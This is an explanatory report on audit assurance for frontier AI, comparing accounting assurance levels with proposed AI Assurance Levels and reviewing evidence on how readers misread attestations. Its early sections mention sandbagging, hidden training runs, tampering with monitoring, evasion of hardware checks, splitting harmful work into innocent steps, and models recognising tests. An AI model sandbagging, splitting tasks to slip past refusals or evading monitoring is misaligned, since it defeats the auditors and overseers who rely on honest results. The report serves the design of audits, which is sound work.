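At AAL-2, the auditor would check the 31% figure directly. The methods include repeating a sample of the company's evaluations, looking for sandbagging and confirming that the tested model is the one in use. In the example conclusion, the auditor reports that it reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An audit at this level can expose cherry-picked results. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it, so a hidden training run could escape notice.

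At AAL-3, any of the company's activities may be in scope, and the auditor can watch major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor might conclude, for example, that computing records show no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. The audit could still miss sophisticated deceptions, such as tampering with the monitoring system or collusion among several parties. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical outsider would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

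AAL-4 is meant for that outsider. Its methods include checks on the computer hardware, separate audit teams and rewards for whistleblowers. In the paper's example conclusion, hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company has kept to agreed restrictions on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Completely new evasion techniques or unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography could still defeat AAL-4. The paper suggests that governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

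Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. With enough investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which drew on internal models from four companies and weeks of testing inside one of them, already had several features of AAL-2.

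#### Why the levels cover whole companies

The paper's main reason for auditing whole companies is what it calls abstraction error. An auditor can be right about the part they examined and wrong about the company. The paper describes four ways this can happen:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor examines the best-behaved model. The released model in the biology example might score 31% while an internal research model scores 60%.
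- **Configuration drift.** The company changes a tool, a filter or an instruction after the audit, and the tested system no longer matches the one in use.
- **Safe parts in an unsafe system.** A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when a program splits the work into many innocent-looking steps.
- **Mismatched security.** The company protects its public product well but leaves the model's weights easy to steal. A thief could then run the model without any safeguards.

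ISAE 3000 handles these problems through the wording of the claim and the assessment of whether an omission would mislead readers. A reviewer who knew about the internal model would have to consider whether omitting it made the claim about the 31% misleading. But a reviewer engaged only on that claim might never learn about the internal model, whereas auditors at the higher AALs routinely look for such things.

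### How the four levels compare with the two

Brundage and colleagues mention limited and reasonable assurance as precedents, but their four levels do not simply divide the same scale more finely.

| | ISAE 3000 | AI Assurance Levels |
|---|---|---|
| What the level describes | How far the reviewer has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion on a claim | Confidence, access, duration, methods and scope together |
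| Minimum work | The reviewer decides | Each level lists typical access and methods |
| Meaning of "limited" | Anything from clearly more than inconsequential to just below reasonable | The lowest of four levels, based mainly on short-term testing |
| Deliberate deception | The reviewer considers intentional misstatement at both levels | Unlikely to be found at AAL-1 and AAL-2, and a central concern at AAL-4 |

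The same work can rank high on one scale and low on the other. A reviewer might spend three weeks testing the developer's records and regrading transcripts, then give reasonable assurance that the 31% matches the logs. That engagement would be too short and too narrow for AAL-2. Conversely, an AAL-3 auditor could spend years at the company and still be unable to give even limited assurance that a model is safe, because that claim is a forecast.

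AAL-1 may also not meet the minimum for limited assurance on some claims. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the company's statements about training and internal processes, and under ISAE 3000 such statements cannot replace other available evidence. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Accountants don't call limited assurance an audit either, so this alone doesn't show that AAL-1 falls short of it. But a reader who knows "limited assurance" from sustainability reports could wrongly assume that an AAL-1 auditor had followed the same rules.

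Brundage and colleagues use the names "moderate" and "high", which the IAASB rejected because nobody could say how much assurance they meant. They partly avoid this problem by describing the work done at each level. These descriptions are the most useful part of the proposal, because someone who reads "AAL-2" can look up roughly what the auditor saw, which the term "limited assurance" does not reveal.

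The paper also proposes that conclusions lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. In the biology example, an auditor might specify that the conclusion about the model's ability lapses if the developer gives the model a new search tool. A reviewer under ISAE 3000 could also include such a condition in the report.

### The dispute over new levels

Brown, who works at the audit firm BABL AI, thinks AI needs new criteria but that the existing assurance levels and rules on independence, evidence and reporting are adequate. He distinguishes assurance from certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An employer can have excellent policies and still use a hiring model that produces biased results, so a certificate for the policies would not show whether the model is biased.

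Brown offers the DSA as proof that the existing framework works. The Commission modelled its audit rules on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. He says auditors could assess compliance with the procedural duties but struggled to assess the behaviour of algorithms, because suitable criteria were largely missing. BABL AI has an interest in this account, since it sells audits and took part in the effort to persuade the Commission to take this approach.

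Brown also finds that auditors lack guidance on systems that give different outputs each time, and that few people have both assurance training and the technical skill to test a model. He thinks the people extending ISAE 3000 to AI audits should address both gaps, as others did for environmental and cybersecurity audits.

The DSA reports support only part of this argument. Holznagel agrees that the criteria were poor, but argues that auditors could have started from the law itself, which they declined to interpret. FTI worked under the same regulation and applied some standards of its own, such as readability tests for X's terms and conditions. Better criteria would have helped EY and KPMG, but missing criteria were not why they refused to reach conclusions on duties under investigation. The auditors also had little reason to be bold, because the platforms choose and pay them and can replace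 a critical auditor, as X did with FTI.

New levels would not remove that incentive by themselves. To address it, Brundage and colleagues also propose that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at AAL-3. They also want a body that audits the auditors. A required minimum of technical work would make it harder to earn a good label by inspecting documents alone. In a DSA audit, for instance, a rule like the one for AAL-2 would have required the auditor to repeat some of the platform's tests of its recommendation system.

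Fixed lists of methods go out of date quickly in AI. A list written in early 2025 might not have included checks for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. ISAE 3000 leaves the methods to the reviewer's judgement, so it is less likely to become obsolete, but a lazy reviewer can use that freedom to do too little.

The two approaches are compatible if each does a separate job. The ISAE 3000 level can describe how strong the conclusion on a particular claim is, and the AAL can describe the reviewer's access. On the biology test, a report could state:

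> We give limited assurance on the developer's statement about the model's ability. We had the access described for AAL-2, except that we did not see records of computing use.

Dropping the words "limited", "moderate" and "high" from the AALs and keeping only the numbers would prevent much of the confusion. Some organisations are already combining accounting standards with AI tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering that pairs an established examination of a company's controls with certification and quarterly retesting of AI agents. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, developed the offering with AIUC, an insurance and standards company. Two of Brundage's co-authors work at AIUC, so the people proposing levels for AI audits overlap with those applying accounting standards to AI.

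### The White House Accord

The argument about levels has become more urgent because six large AI companies now have to find auditors. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the two-page text, which sets out four layers of control:

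1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

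Mascellino's summary mentions neither limited nor reasonable assurance. Desai objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, but her objection is valid. One developer could keep its promise by hiring an evaluator for three weeks of tests, and another by commissioning a long examination of its controls.

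The third layer resembles the FTC's order on Facebook, because in both cases the company designs its controls and an outsider assesses whether they work. A reviewer could give reasonable assurance that they do if the company described its controls precisely and kept good records. But the Facebook case shows that controls can work as described and still miss the harm people care about, so the accord's auditors would need to consider whether the controls are adequate as well as whether staff follow them.

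#### The deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. According to Stan, the companies agreed in December 2026 that by the end of the month they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene the independent board committee.

The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. A reviewer has to judge the criteria before accepting an assurance engagement, and these standards would be an important part of them. A firm could advise a company on what to write, but it would then be assessing its own advice. Desai warns about this situation, in which a firm evaluates controls that it helped design. It would be safer to choose the auditor in December, let the company write its standards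 alone, and agree on the level of assurance once the auditor has read them.

The wording of the December commitment adds another difficulty. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". In Stan's table, only the internal team does the monitoring. If the external auditor also monitored the models from day to day, it would become part of the company's controls and could not assess them independently. "Model safety" is also much broader than whether controls work, and a reviewer cannot honestly give either level of assurance on it.

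Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline. In Mascellino's summary, they report to the board committee, with no mention of publication. A company could fulfil the accord with a private report, leaving the public without a conclusion to rely on at any level of assurance.

### Legislation in the United States

The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the White House had announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it morally binding and continued to oppose federal legislation, while Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made the proposals of an earlier House AI task force obsolete.

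Several states are considering a role for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess AI models or applications. In April 2026 Virginia's legislature directed its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a framework for them was feasible and to report by 1 November. According to Brown, the commission had to consider whether metrics for risk exist, what standards there are for reducing risk, how people evaluate whether risk-reduction measures work, and what other states do.

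These questions concern criteria and methods. Brown's list does not include how confident a verifier must be or how it should word a conclusion. If a state leaves this open, an AAL-1 evaluator and a reviewer giving reasonable assurance could both use the word "verified". Judging from the DSA, a law should also name the claims the level applies to. Otherwise verifiers could meet a demanding standard on the easy claims and decline to reach a conclusion on the hard ones.

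## How readers misread the two levels

A law or a contract can specify the level of assurance, but readers decide how much to trust the result. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers expect from an auditor and what the auditor provides. They have known about this gap since the 1970s, and ACCA, an international body for accountants, sees little evidence that it has narrowed. ACCA says this is partly because the public expects more as auditors become able to do more.

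Someone who reads an attestation about the biology test could go wrong in five ways.

| Misreading | What the reader might think |
|---|---|
| Limited assurance is a clean bill of health | The reviewer found no problems, so there are none |
| The two levels are the same | An expert approved the result, and the wording is a formality |
| The negative form is worthless | The reviewer did not dare to say that the result was right |
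| Reasonable assurance is certainty | The score cannot be wrong |
| The conclusion covers more than it does | The 31% is right, so the model is safe |

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with company reports. Typically, people read an invented company's sustainability report with one of several assurance reports attached, then rate how much they believe the company's report.

### Taking limited assurance for a clean bill of health

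*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) compared 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, with 110 auditors who had an average of 8.7 years' experience. Participants read about an electronics manufacturer under pressure to use less fresh water and saw a graph showing it had beaten its target. They then read either a limited or a reasonable assurance report. They rated how sure they were that the company's account of its water use was fairly stated, accurate and complete, using 11-point scales.

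The students were less confident after reading the limited assurance report than after reading the reasonable assurance one. But they trusted limited assurance significantly more than the auditors did, while there was no such gap for reasonable assurance.

People who skim a real report don't get the help the students had, so they may well overestimate limited assurance by more than the students did. The students' limited assurance report included the usual statement that a review is "substantially less in scope than an examination". They also had to answer questions about the materials correctly, with feedback and another attempt if they made a mistake.

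The auditors saw a large difference between the levels. If the groups were of equal size, the test statistics imply that the average ratings were roughly 0.85 to 1 standard deviation apart. The average auditor who read a reasonable assurance report was therefore more confident than about 80% to 85% of the auditors who read a limited assurance report.

Auditors are a sensible benchmark, but they could be wrong too. Bhaskar and colleagues treat the auditors' answers as a description of what auditors think assurance provides, not as the correct answer. To establish who was right, researchers would have to measure how often companies' claims turn out to be wrong after a clean limited assurance report. The earlier Bayes' rule calculation showed that this rate depends on how likely the reviewer was to catch an error, which varies widely within limited assurance.

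Practitioners also vary in how they use the lower level. *The different types of assurance services and levels of assurance provided* (Hasan, Maijoor and colleagues, 2005) analysed a survey of 56 assurance firms in 11 countries, including details of 166 engagements at what the profession then called a moderate level. It reported differences between the five largest audit firms and the others. A reader who has learned what limited assurance means at one firm may therefore misunderstand what it means at another.

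#### Good news and bad news

Sheldon and Jenkins (2020), in *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance on the believability*, recruited 153 people in the United States through Amazon's crowdsourcing service, Mechanical Turk. The participants had some general business knowledge and investing experience, but were not experts on environmental reports. Each read an invented company's report on its greenhouse gas emissions, which were either better or worse than the industry average. The report came with no assurance, limited assurance or reasonable assurance.

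Without assurance, people believed bad news more readily than good news, presumably because a company has little reason to invent bad news about itself. Either level of assurance removed this difference. Limited assurance made good news significantly more believable than no assurance did, and neither level changed how much people believed bad news. Sheldon and Jenkins warn that companies might use limited assurance to manage the impression they make.

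The biology result of 31% favors the developer because it is below the danger threshold. If the model had scored 60%, most readers would probably have believed the developer without a reviewer. Developers therefore have most reason to buy an attestation when a result is reassuring, because even limited assurance can then change readers' minds. This is legitimate if the reviewer checked thoroughly, but the reviewer who catches only 10% of errors can write the same sentence.

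### Seeing no difference between the levels

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether readers can tell limited from reasonable assurance. *Perceptions of messages conveyed by review and audit reports* (Gay, Schelluch and Baines, 1998) studied how people read review and audit reports on company accounts. *Understanding assurance services reports* (Roebuck, Simnett and Ho, 2000) varied how much work the reviewer described. *An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance* (Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett, 2003) compared a traditional high assurance report with four that offered less assurance.

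Two other experiments varied both the assurance level and the reviewer's profession. Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), in *Assurance of sustainability reports*, compared a top-tier accounting firm with a specialist consultant. *Investors’ Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) compared audit firms with other reviewers.

| Experiment | Readers | Did they distinguish stronger from weaker assurance? |
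|---|---|---|
| Gay and colleagues, 1998 | Users of audit and review reports | Yes, they saw more assurance in the positive form |
| Roebuck and colleagues, 2000 | Shareholders | No, when only the description of the work differed |
| Hasan and colleagues, 2003 | 792 shareholders | Generally yes |
| Hodge and colleagues, 2009 | Users of sustainability reports | Not overall |
| Sheldon and Jenkins, 2020 | 153 members of the public | No |
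| Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025 | 117 MBA students | Yes, but less sharply than auditors |
| *Investors’ Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures*, 2026 | MBA and doctoral business students in Egypt | Yes, on every main measure |

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the reports. Roebuck and colleagues left readers to infer the level from the nature of the engagement and the description of the work. Bhaskar and colleagues named the level in their limited assurance report and explained that a stronger one existed. Readers are much more likely to notice a difference when the report states it.

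Sheldon and Jenkins also used small groups, with 153 people spread over six versions, or about 25 each. By a common rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups of 25 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. That is almost as large as the difference the experienced auditors saw, so the study could easily have missed a smaller but real difference among ordinary readers. For the same reason, the finding that limited assurance significantly helped good news, while reasonable assurance did not, does not show that people trust limited assurance more.

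The experiments also gave participants different tasks. The Egyptian students judged a possible investment, reporting how much they relied on the information, what they thought the shares were worth and whether they would invest. Sheldon and Jenkins deliberately avoided casting participants as investors and asked them how believable the report was. People with money at stake, even imaginary money, may read more carefully.

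On balance, readers can distinguish the two levels if the report explains the difference and something prompts them to pay attention. Many readers of AI model reports will have neither the explanation nor the prompt. Investors' stated preferences are also a poor guide to how they read. Bhaskar and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 75% of investors said they would gain most confidence from assurance at the level of company accounts (reasonable assurance), but an investor with that preference could still overlook the word "limited" in a report.

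#### Does it matter who signs?

Hodge and colleagues found that people trusted reasonable assurance more when it came from the accounting firm than from the consultant, but the reviewer's profession made no difference for limited assurance. In the Egyptian experiment, the reviewer's profession had no significant effect of its own. Students responded better to reasonable assurance from a reviewer outside the audit profession than to limited assurance from an audit firm.

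This matters for AI because the people best able to judge a biology test or an elicitation method often work at technical nonprofits. Readers will undervalue a positive opinion from such a group if Hodge and colleagues' result applies, but will give it full credit if the Egyptian result does. The experiments were 17 years apart and measured different reactions, so there is no good reason to assume either result settles the question for AI.

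### Distrusting the negative form

Some readers make the opposite mistake and undervalue limited assurance. Sheldon and Jenkins describe a 2018 study by Rivière-Giordano and colleagues in which financial analysts were less likely to recommend a company with a lower level of assurance on its environmental information than one with no assurance.

*User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*, an earlier dissertation by Sheldon, gives a possible explanation. The wording of a limited assurance report makes clear that the company could have sought a higher level and did not. An analyst may then wonder what the company was afraid of, a question that doesn't arise when a company has no assurance report.

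This seems to conflict with the finding that limited assurance makes good news more believable, but the readers and their tasks differed. The analysts make investment recommendations and probably know that a stronger level exists. The people Sheldon and Jenkins recruited had no such expertise and only had to say whether they believed the report. An attestation about an AI evaluation will have both kinds of readers, so the same sentence could make the public too confident and experts too suspicious.

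The double negative itself may not be the main cause of distrust. Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett tested four weaker reports, and shareholders saw no significant difference in assurance between one with a negative conclusion and one with a positive conclusion. Gay and colleagues found that people took more assurance from the positive form, but they compared audits with reviews, which differ in more than the wording of the conclusion.

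Readers are sometimes right to be suspicious of a limited assurance conclusion about the biology test. The developer may have chosen limited assurance to save money, or because it refused to show anyone its logs. But even with complete access, a reviewer can seldom give more than limited assurance on the claim that the test could reveal the model's full ability. A reader who takes the lower level as a sign of concealment would then be blaming the developer for a limitation of current science. The reviewer can prevent this by stating why the level is limited.

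### Taking reasonable assurance for certainty

Research on company audits has long suggested that investors put more trust in audited accounts than auditors think they should. *The expanded audit report* (1997) describes a study of the short audit report used in Britain until 1993. Auditors and readers differed significantly on 14 of the 18 aspects of an audit that the study measured.

According to Bhaskar and colleagues' account of earlier research, auditors and investors came to agree on what the wording of an audit report meant, but not on how much work an auditor should do before signing it. An investor can know that reasonable assurance is "high but not absolute" and still assume that the auditor checked every invoice.

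Bhaskar and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Heltzer, McEnroe and Mindak which found that expectation gaps for reasonable assurance were shrinking, a more hopeful view than ACCA's. In Bhaskar and colleagues' own experiment, the students trusted reasonable assurance no more than the auditors did. This suggests that readers are less likely to overestimate reasonable assurance than limited assurance, at least for a company's water use. The experiment does not show that either group understood how often a positive opinion is wrong.

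The remaining risk is easier to see across many opinions than in one. In the earlier example, about 1.2% of the claims that the thorough reviewer cleared were still wrong. If such reviewers cleared 100 claims about different AI models, and the errors were independent, a government that treated every clean opinion as settled fact would have about a 70% chance of accepting at least one materially wrong claim.

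In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), Ema, Sato and colleagues expect a similar gap for AI. They argue that society may want audits to guarantee that AI services work perfectly and are safe, but technical difficulties may limit auditors to checking the company's internal controls. They also ask how far an auditor would be responsible if it gave a clean opinion on the safety of a self-driving car's AI system and the system then caused an accident. If readers and courts take the opinion for a guarantee, few auditors will want to give such an opinion.

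### Extending a conclusion beyond its scope

A reader can understand the level of assurance and still apply it to the wrong claim. In the Egyptian experiment, reasonable assurance made the students more willing to rely on a company's sustainability information, but it also improved their opinion of the company's sustainability performance, even though checking a company's emissions figures does not reduce its emissions.

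This reaction is partly reasonable. Readers who doubted a good result should think better of the company once they have more reason to believe the result, and a positive opinion on the 31% should make a reader somewhat less worried about the model. The mistake is to treat assurance on the score as assurance on safety without asking whether the test could reveal the model's ability.

Reasonable assurance can also lead readers to trust the people who published the result. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, students considered managers more credible on sustainability if they had chosen reasonable assurance. Auditors did not consider them more credible, perhaps because they knew that limited assurance was the usual choice. Fewer than 10% of the reporting companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, had chosen reasonable assurance. An AI developer that obtained reasonable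 assurance on an easy claim, such as the number of successful runs, might likewise gain a reputation for openness that its treatment of harder claims did not justify.

Readers may even believe a report is assured when it is not. Sheldon and Jenkins caution that this might happen with environmental reports, and ask whether companies should have to state explicitly that a report has not been assured. The same requirement would help in a model report with ten tests, only one of which has been reviewed. The developer could mark each of the other nine results "not reviewed", so that readers would not have to infer this from a list of what the reviewer covered.

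#### Several levels in one report

Readers may also misread reports that combine the two levels. Sheldon's dissertation tested hybrid assurance, in which a reviewer gives reasonable assurance on some of the information and limited assurance on the rest. Investors without professional training generally considered a company's report with hybrid assurance as credible and reliable as one with either level alone.

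This result has two plausible explanations. The investors may have merged the two conclusions into a general impression that somebody had checked the report. Or they may have seen little difference between the levels, in which case combining them would not matter to them either. Under either explanation, if an AI reviewer gives separate conclusions on the score and the model's ability, a heading above each may not be enough to keep readers from confusing them.

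Each conclusion should state its subject and its limits. In the Facebook privacy assessment, for example, readers could easily mistake an opinion that the company's controls were working for an opinion that users' data was safe.

### Which changes in wording help

#### Contrasting statements

The most useful remedy is to explain each level by comparing it with the other. In *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, Low and Boo (2012) tested statements that compared the amount of evidence and the level of assurance, and measured how much each participant already knew about assurance.

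| Where the contrasting statement appeared | Readers who knew less | Readers who knew more |
|---|---|---|
| In neither report | Could not distinguish the levels | Could not distinguish the levels |
| In the limited assurance report only | Could not distinguish them | Could distinguish them |
| In both reports | Could distinguish them | Could distinguish them more strongly |

The middle row describes the usual practice, since a reasonable assurance report does not have to mention limited assurance. The help therefore goes to people who already understand assurance rather than to those who need it most.

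The students in Bhaskar and colleagues' study noticed a difference between the two levels, even though only the limited assurance report compared them. They may have known more than Low and Boo's less informed readers, and the questions they answered also drew attention to the level. They still disagreed with the auditors about the size of the difference. A contrasting statement can therefore keep readers from confusing the levels, but they may still trust limited assurance too much.

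If the reviewer writes in a reasonable assurance report that the opinion rests on much more evidence than limited assurance would need, some readers may take this as a promise of certainty. The reviewer can reduce that risk by adding that a material error is still possible.

#### Longer descriptions

There is less evidence that describing the work at greater length changes how much assurance readers see in a report. In Roebuck and colleagues' experiment, shareholders saw no more assurance in a report that described more work. They did see more assurance in a report on past events than in one on the future.

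This is a problem for the standards, which rely on the summary of work to distinguish a thorough limited assurance engagement from a weak one. If readers respond like the shareholders in Roebuck and colleagues' study, they will trust both equally. The IAASB's sample reports are little help because they illustrate only the summary's possible position, structure and general content.

The shareholders' response to the subject is more encouraging, because it suggests that readers might rightly put less trust in a conclusion about what a model could do in future than in one about the runs a developer has already made. The reviewer can help by making clear which conclusion is about recorded events and which is partly a forecast.

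Readers do learn some things from longer reports. Kelly's *Bankers' and Investors' Perceptions of the Auditor's Role in Financial Statement Reporting* tested a revised American audit report on 50 bankers and 50 investors. The new wording significantly improved their understanding of an audit's purpose and of management's responsibility for the accounts. It did not change the investors' view of how much responsibility the auditor took. In the British study, an expanded report modelled on the American one also changed readers' perceptions.

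In Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett's experiment, shareholders took more assurance from an opinion on the reviewer's procedures than from a positive conclusion with a paragraph on its limitations. A paragraph about limits may therefore do more to keep readers from taking too much assurance than a description of procedures, which can sound impressive. A list of three interviews, two recalculations and a sample of 24 transcripts looks thorough to someone who does not know what is missing from it. In a limited assurance report on the biology test, the reviewer should probably state the most important thing they did not do before listing what they did.

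#### Graded scales and percentages

A scale with more than two steps would allow finer distinctions. In 1997 the International Auditing Practices Committee, the IAASB's predecessor, proposed that reports express assurance on a continuum from absolute to low, without stating the exact position. Roebuck and colleagues tested this proposal. Shareholders wanted such reports, but many did not find the format useful for making decisions.

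The experiment is evidence against making readers work out the grade for themselves, but it did not test a scale that states the grade, such as the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Readers could misread such a scale in new ways, for example by assuming that AAL-2 provides twice as much certainty as AAL-1, or that every claim in the report has the same grade.

A percentage would be easier to understand but harder to justify. Most people would understand the statement that about one in ten claims like this turns out to be wrong, but a reviewer would need a long record of similar claims, including which ones failed, to make it honestly. Reviewers of AI evaluations do not have such a record yet, so a figure of 90% would be a personal judgement that looks like a measurement. If a reviewer does give a number, the report should say that it is an estimate and explain where it came from.

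### From investors to readers of AI safety reports

Investors and readers of AI safety reports both depend on a reviewer who has seen more than they have. But the participants in these experiments had more information than a reader of an AI safety report does. The students in Bhaskar and colleagues' study could see the company's water target, its results and a graph. A reader of the biology result sees a score on 200 secret tasks and cannot tell whether 31% is plausible.

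Readers therefore rely more on an attestation when the developer withholds its method, and misreading it does more damage. *Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures* explains its results partly by cognitive load, the idea that people rely on simple signals when information is complicated. If that is right, readers who cannot inspect an AI evaluation will probably rely on the reviewer's conclusion even more than investors do.

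Readers of AI reports are also less familiar with assurance than investors, who have seen audited accounts for generations. Bhaskar and colleagues expect gaps to be largest where the kind of assurance is new. Low and Boo's less informed readers are probably the best guide to how the general public will read an AI attestation. Regulators and safety researchers know more about AI but not necessarily about accounting, and may be as suspicious as the analysts. A safety researcher who has read hundreds of evaluations might never have learned that "nothing has come to our attention" is a standard phrase backed by a required amount of work.

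Many people will never open the reviewer's report and will see only a headline, a social media post or the developer's own summary. These may include the conclusion but leave out the warning that follows it. Changing the report's wording cannot help readers who never see it. The experiments showed every participant the full text, so their results are optimistic in this respect.

Readers who already think that AI companies hide bad results may instead dismiss limited assurance, and perhaps reasonable assurance too if the company paid for it. The experiments used invented companies with no reputation, so they provide little evidence on how strong the effect of prior distrust would be.

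Bhaskar and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where the law requires a report or its assurance. Most attestations about AI evaluations are voluntary today, which is closer to the setting they studied, so readers can still treat a developer's choice of level as a sign of its confidence. If a law made limited assurance compulsory, readers could no longer learn anything about a developer from its use of that level, and experts would have less reason to hold it against the developer.

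The direction of the mistakes probably carries over to AI reports better than their size. Some readers will probably confuse the levels, and others will probably trust limited assurance too much. But the size of an effect measured on MBA students and water use is not a reasonable estimate for regulators reading about biological weapons.

#### Testing a draft on its readers

A reviewer who wants better evidence could test the wording by showing people the published biology result with either a limited or a reasonable assurance conclusion, and with or without a contrasting statement. By the same rule of thumb as before, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 people in each of the four groups, or 256 in all.

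The questions should have right answers. Ratings of confidence cannot reveal whether a reader has misunderstood the report or simply disagrees with it. The test could instead ask:

- Did the reviewer conclude that the model is safe?
- Could the score still be materially wrong?
- Did the reviewer check the developer's other tests?
- Would the other level of assurance have required more work or less?

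Showing a draft to even a dozen people from the intended audience could expose a badly misleading sentence before publication. The reviewer could also give some of them only the developer's summary, to learn how people who read nothing else understand the conclusion. If half of those readers believed the reviewer had declared the model safe, the developer should change the summary.

### A positive and a negative sentence about the biology test

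A report on the invented developer might contain one positive conclusion, about the score, and one negative conclusion, about the model's ability. In their shortest form, they could read:

> In our opinion, the developer has fairly stated its model's score as 31%.

> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the test was inadequate to show whether the model could reach 50%.

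The positive sentence is clear, but many readers will take it too far. They may assume that 31% is the most the model can do, or that a score below the threshold makes the model safe. The reviewer could add the limits and a comparison with the other level:

> In our opinion, the developer has fairly stated that its model succeeded in 31% of the 1,000 recorded runs. This opinion provides reasonable assurance, which required more evidence than limited assurance, but a material error is still possible. We give no opinion on whether better methods could raise the score or whether the model is safe.

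Low and Boo's results support the comparison. There is less direct evidence for the sentence about what the opinion leaves out, which is a precaution against readers reading more into the opinion than it covers. The words "recorded runs" also matter because they may prompt readers to ask whether there were other runs.

The negative sentence is open to two opposite mistakes. A member of the public may conclude that the model cannot reach 50%, while an expert may conclude that the reviewer was avoiding a firm answer. A fuller version could address both:

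> A specialist spent three weeks trying to raise the score and reached 34%. Based on this and our other work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the test was inadequate to show whether the attacker described in the protocol could reach 50%. This is limited assurance, which is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. A method we did not try might still reach 50%. We gave this level because nobody can yet list all the methods worth trying, not because the developer asked us to do less.

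The final sentence belongs only if it is true. If the developer had refused to pay for more than three weeks of work, the reviewer should write that instead. The 34% helps an expert judge how hard the specialist tried, but Roebuck and colleagues' results suggest that a description of the work may not influence every reader.

Both versions are several times as long as the originals, and a journalist or the developer may quote only part of them. The contract could require the developer to include the level of assurance and the main limitation whenever it quotes a conclusion. For readers who will see only one line, the reviewer could supply an approved summary:

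> The reviewer confirmed the 31% score with reasonable assurance, gave only limited assurance that the test could reveal the model's ability, and did not assess whether the model is safe.
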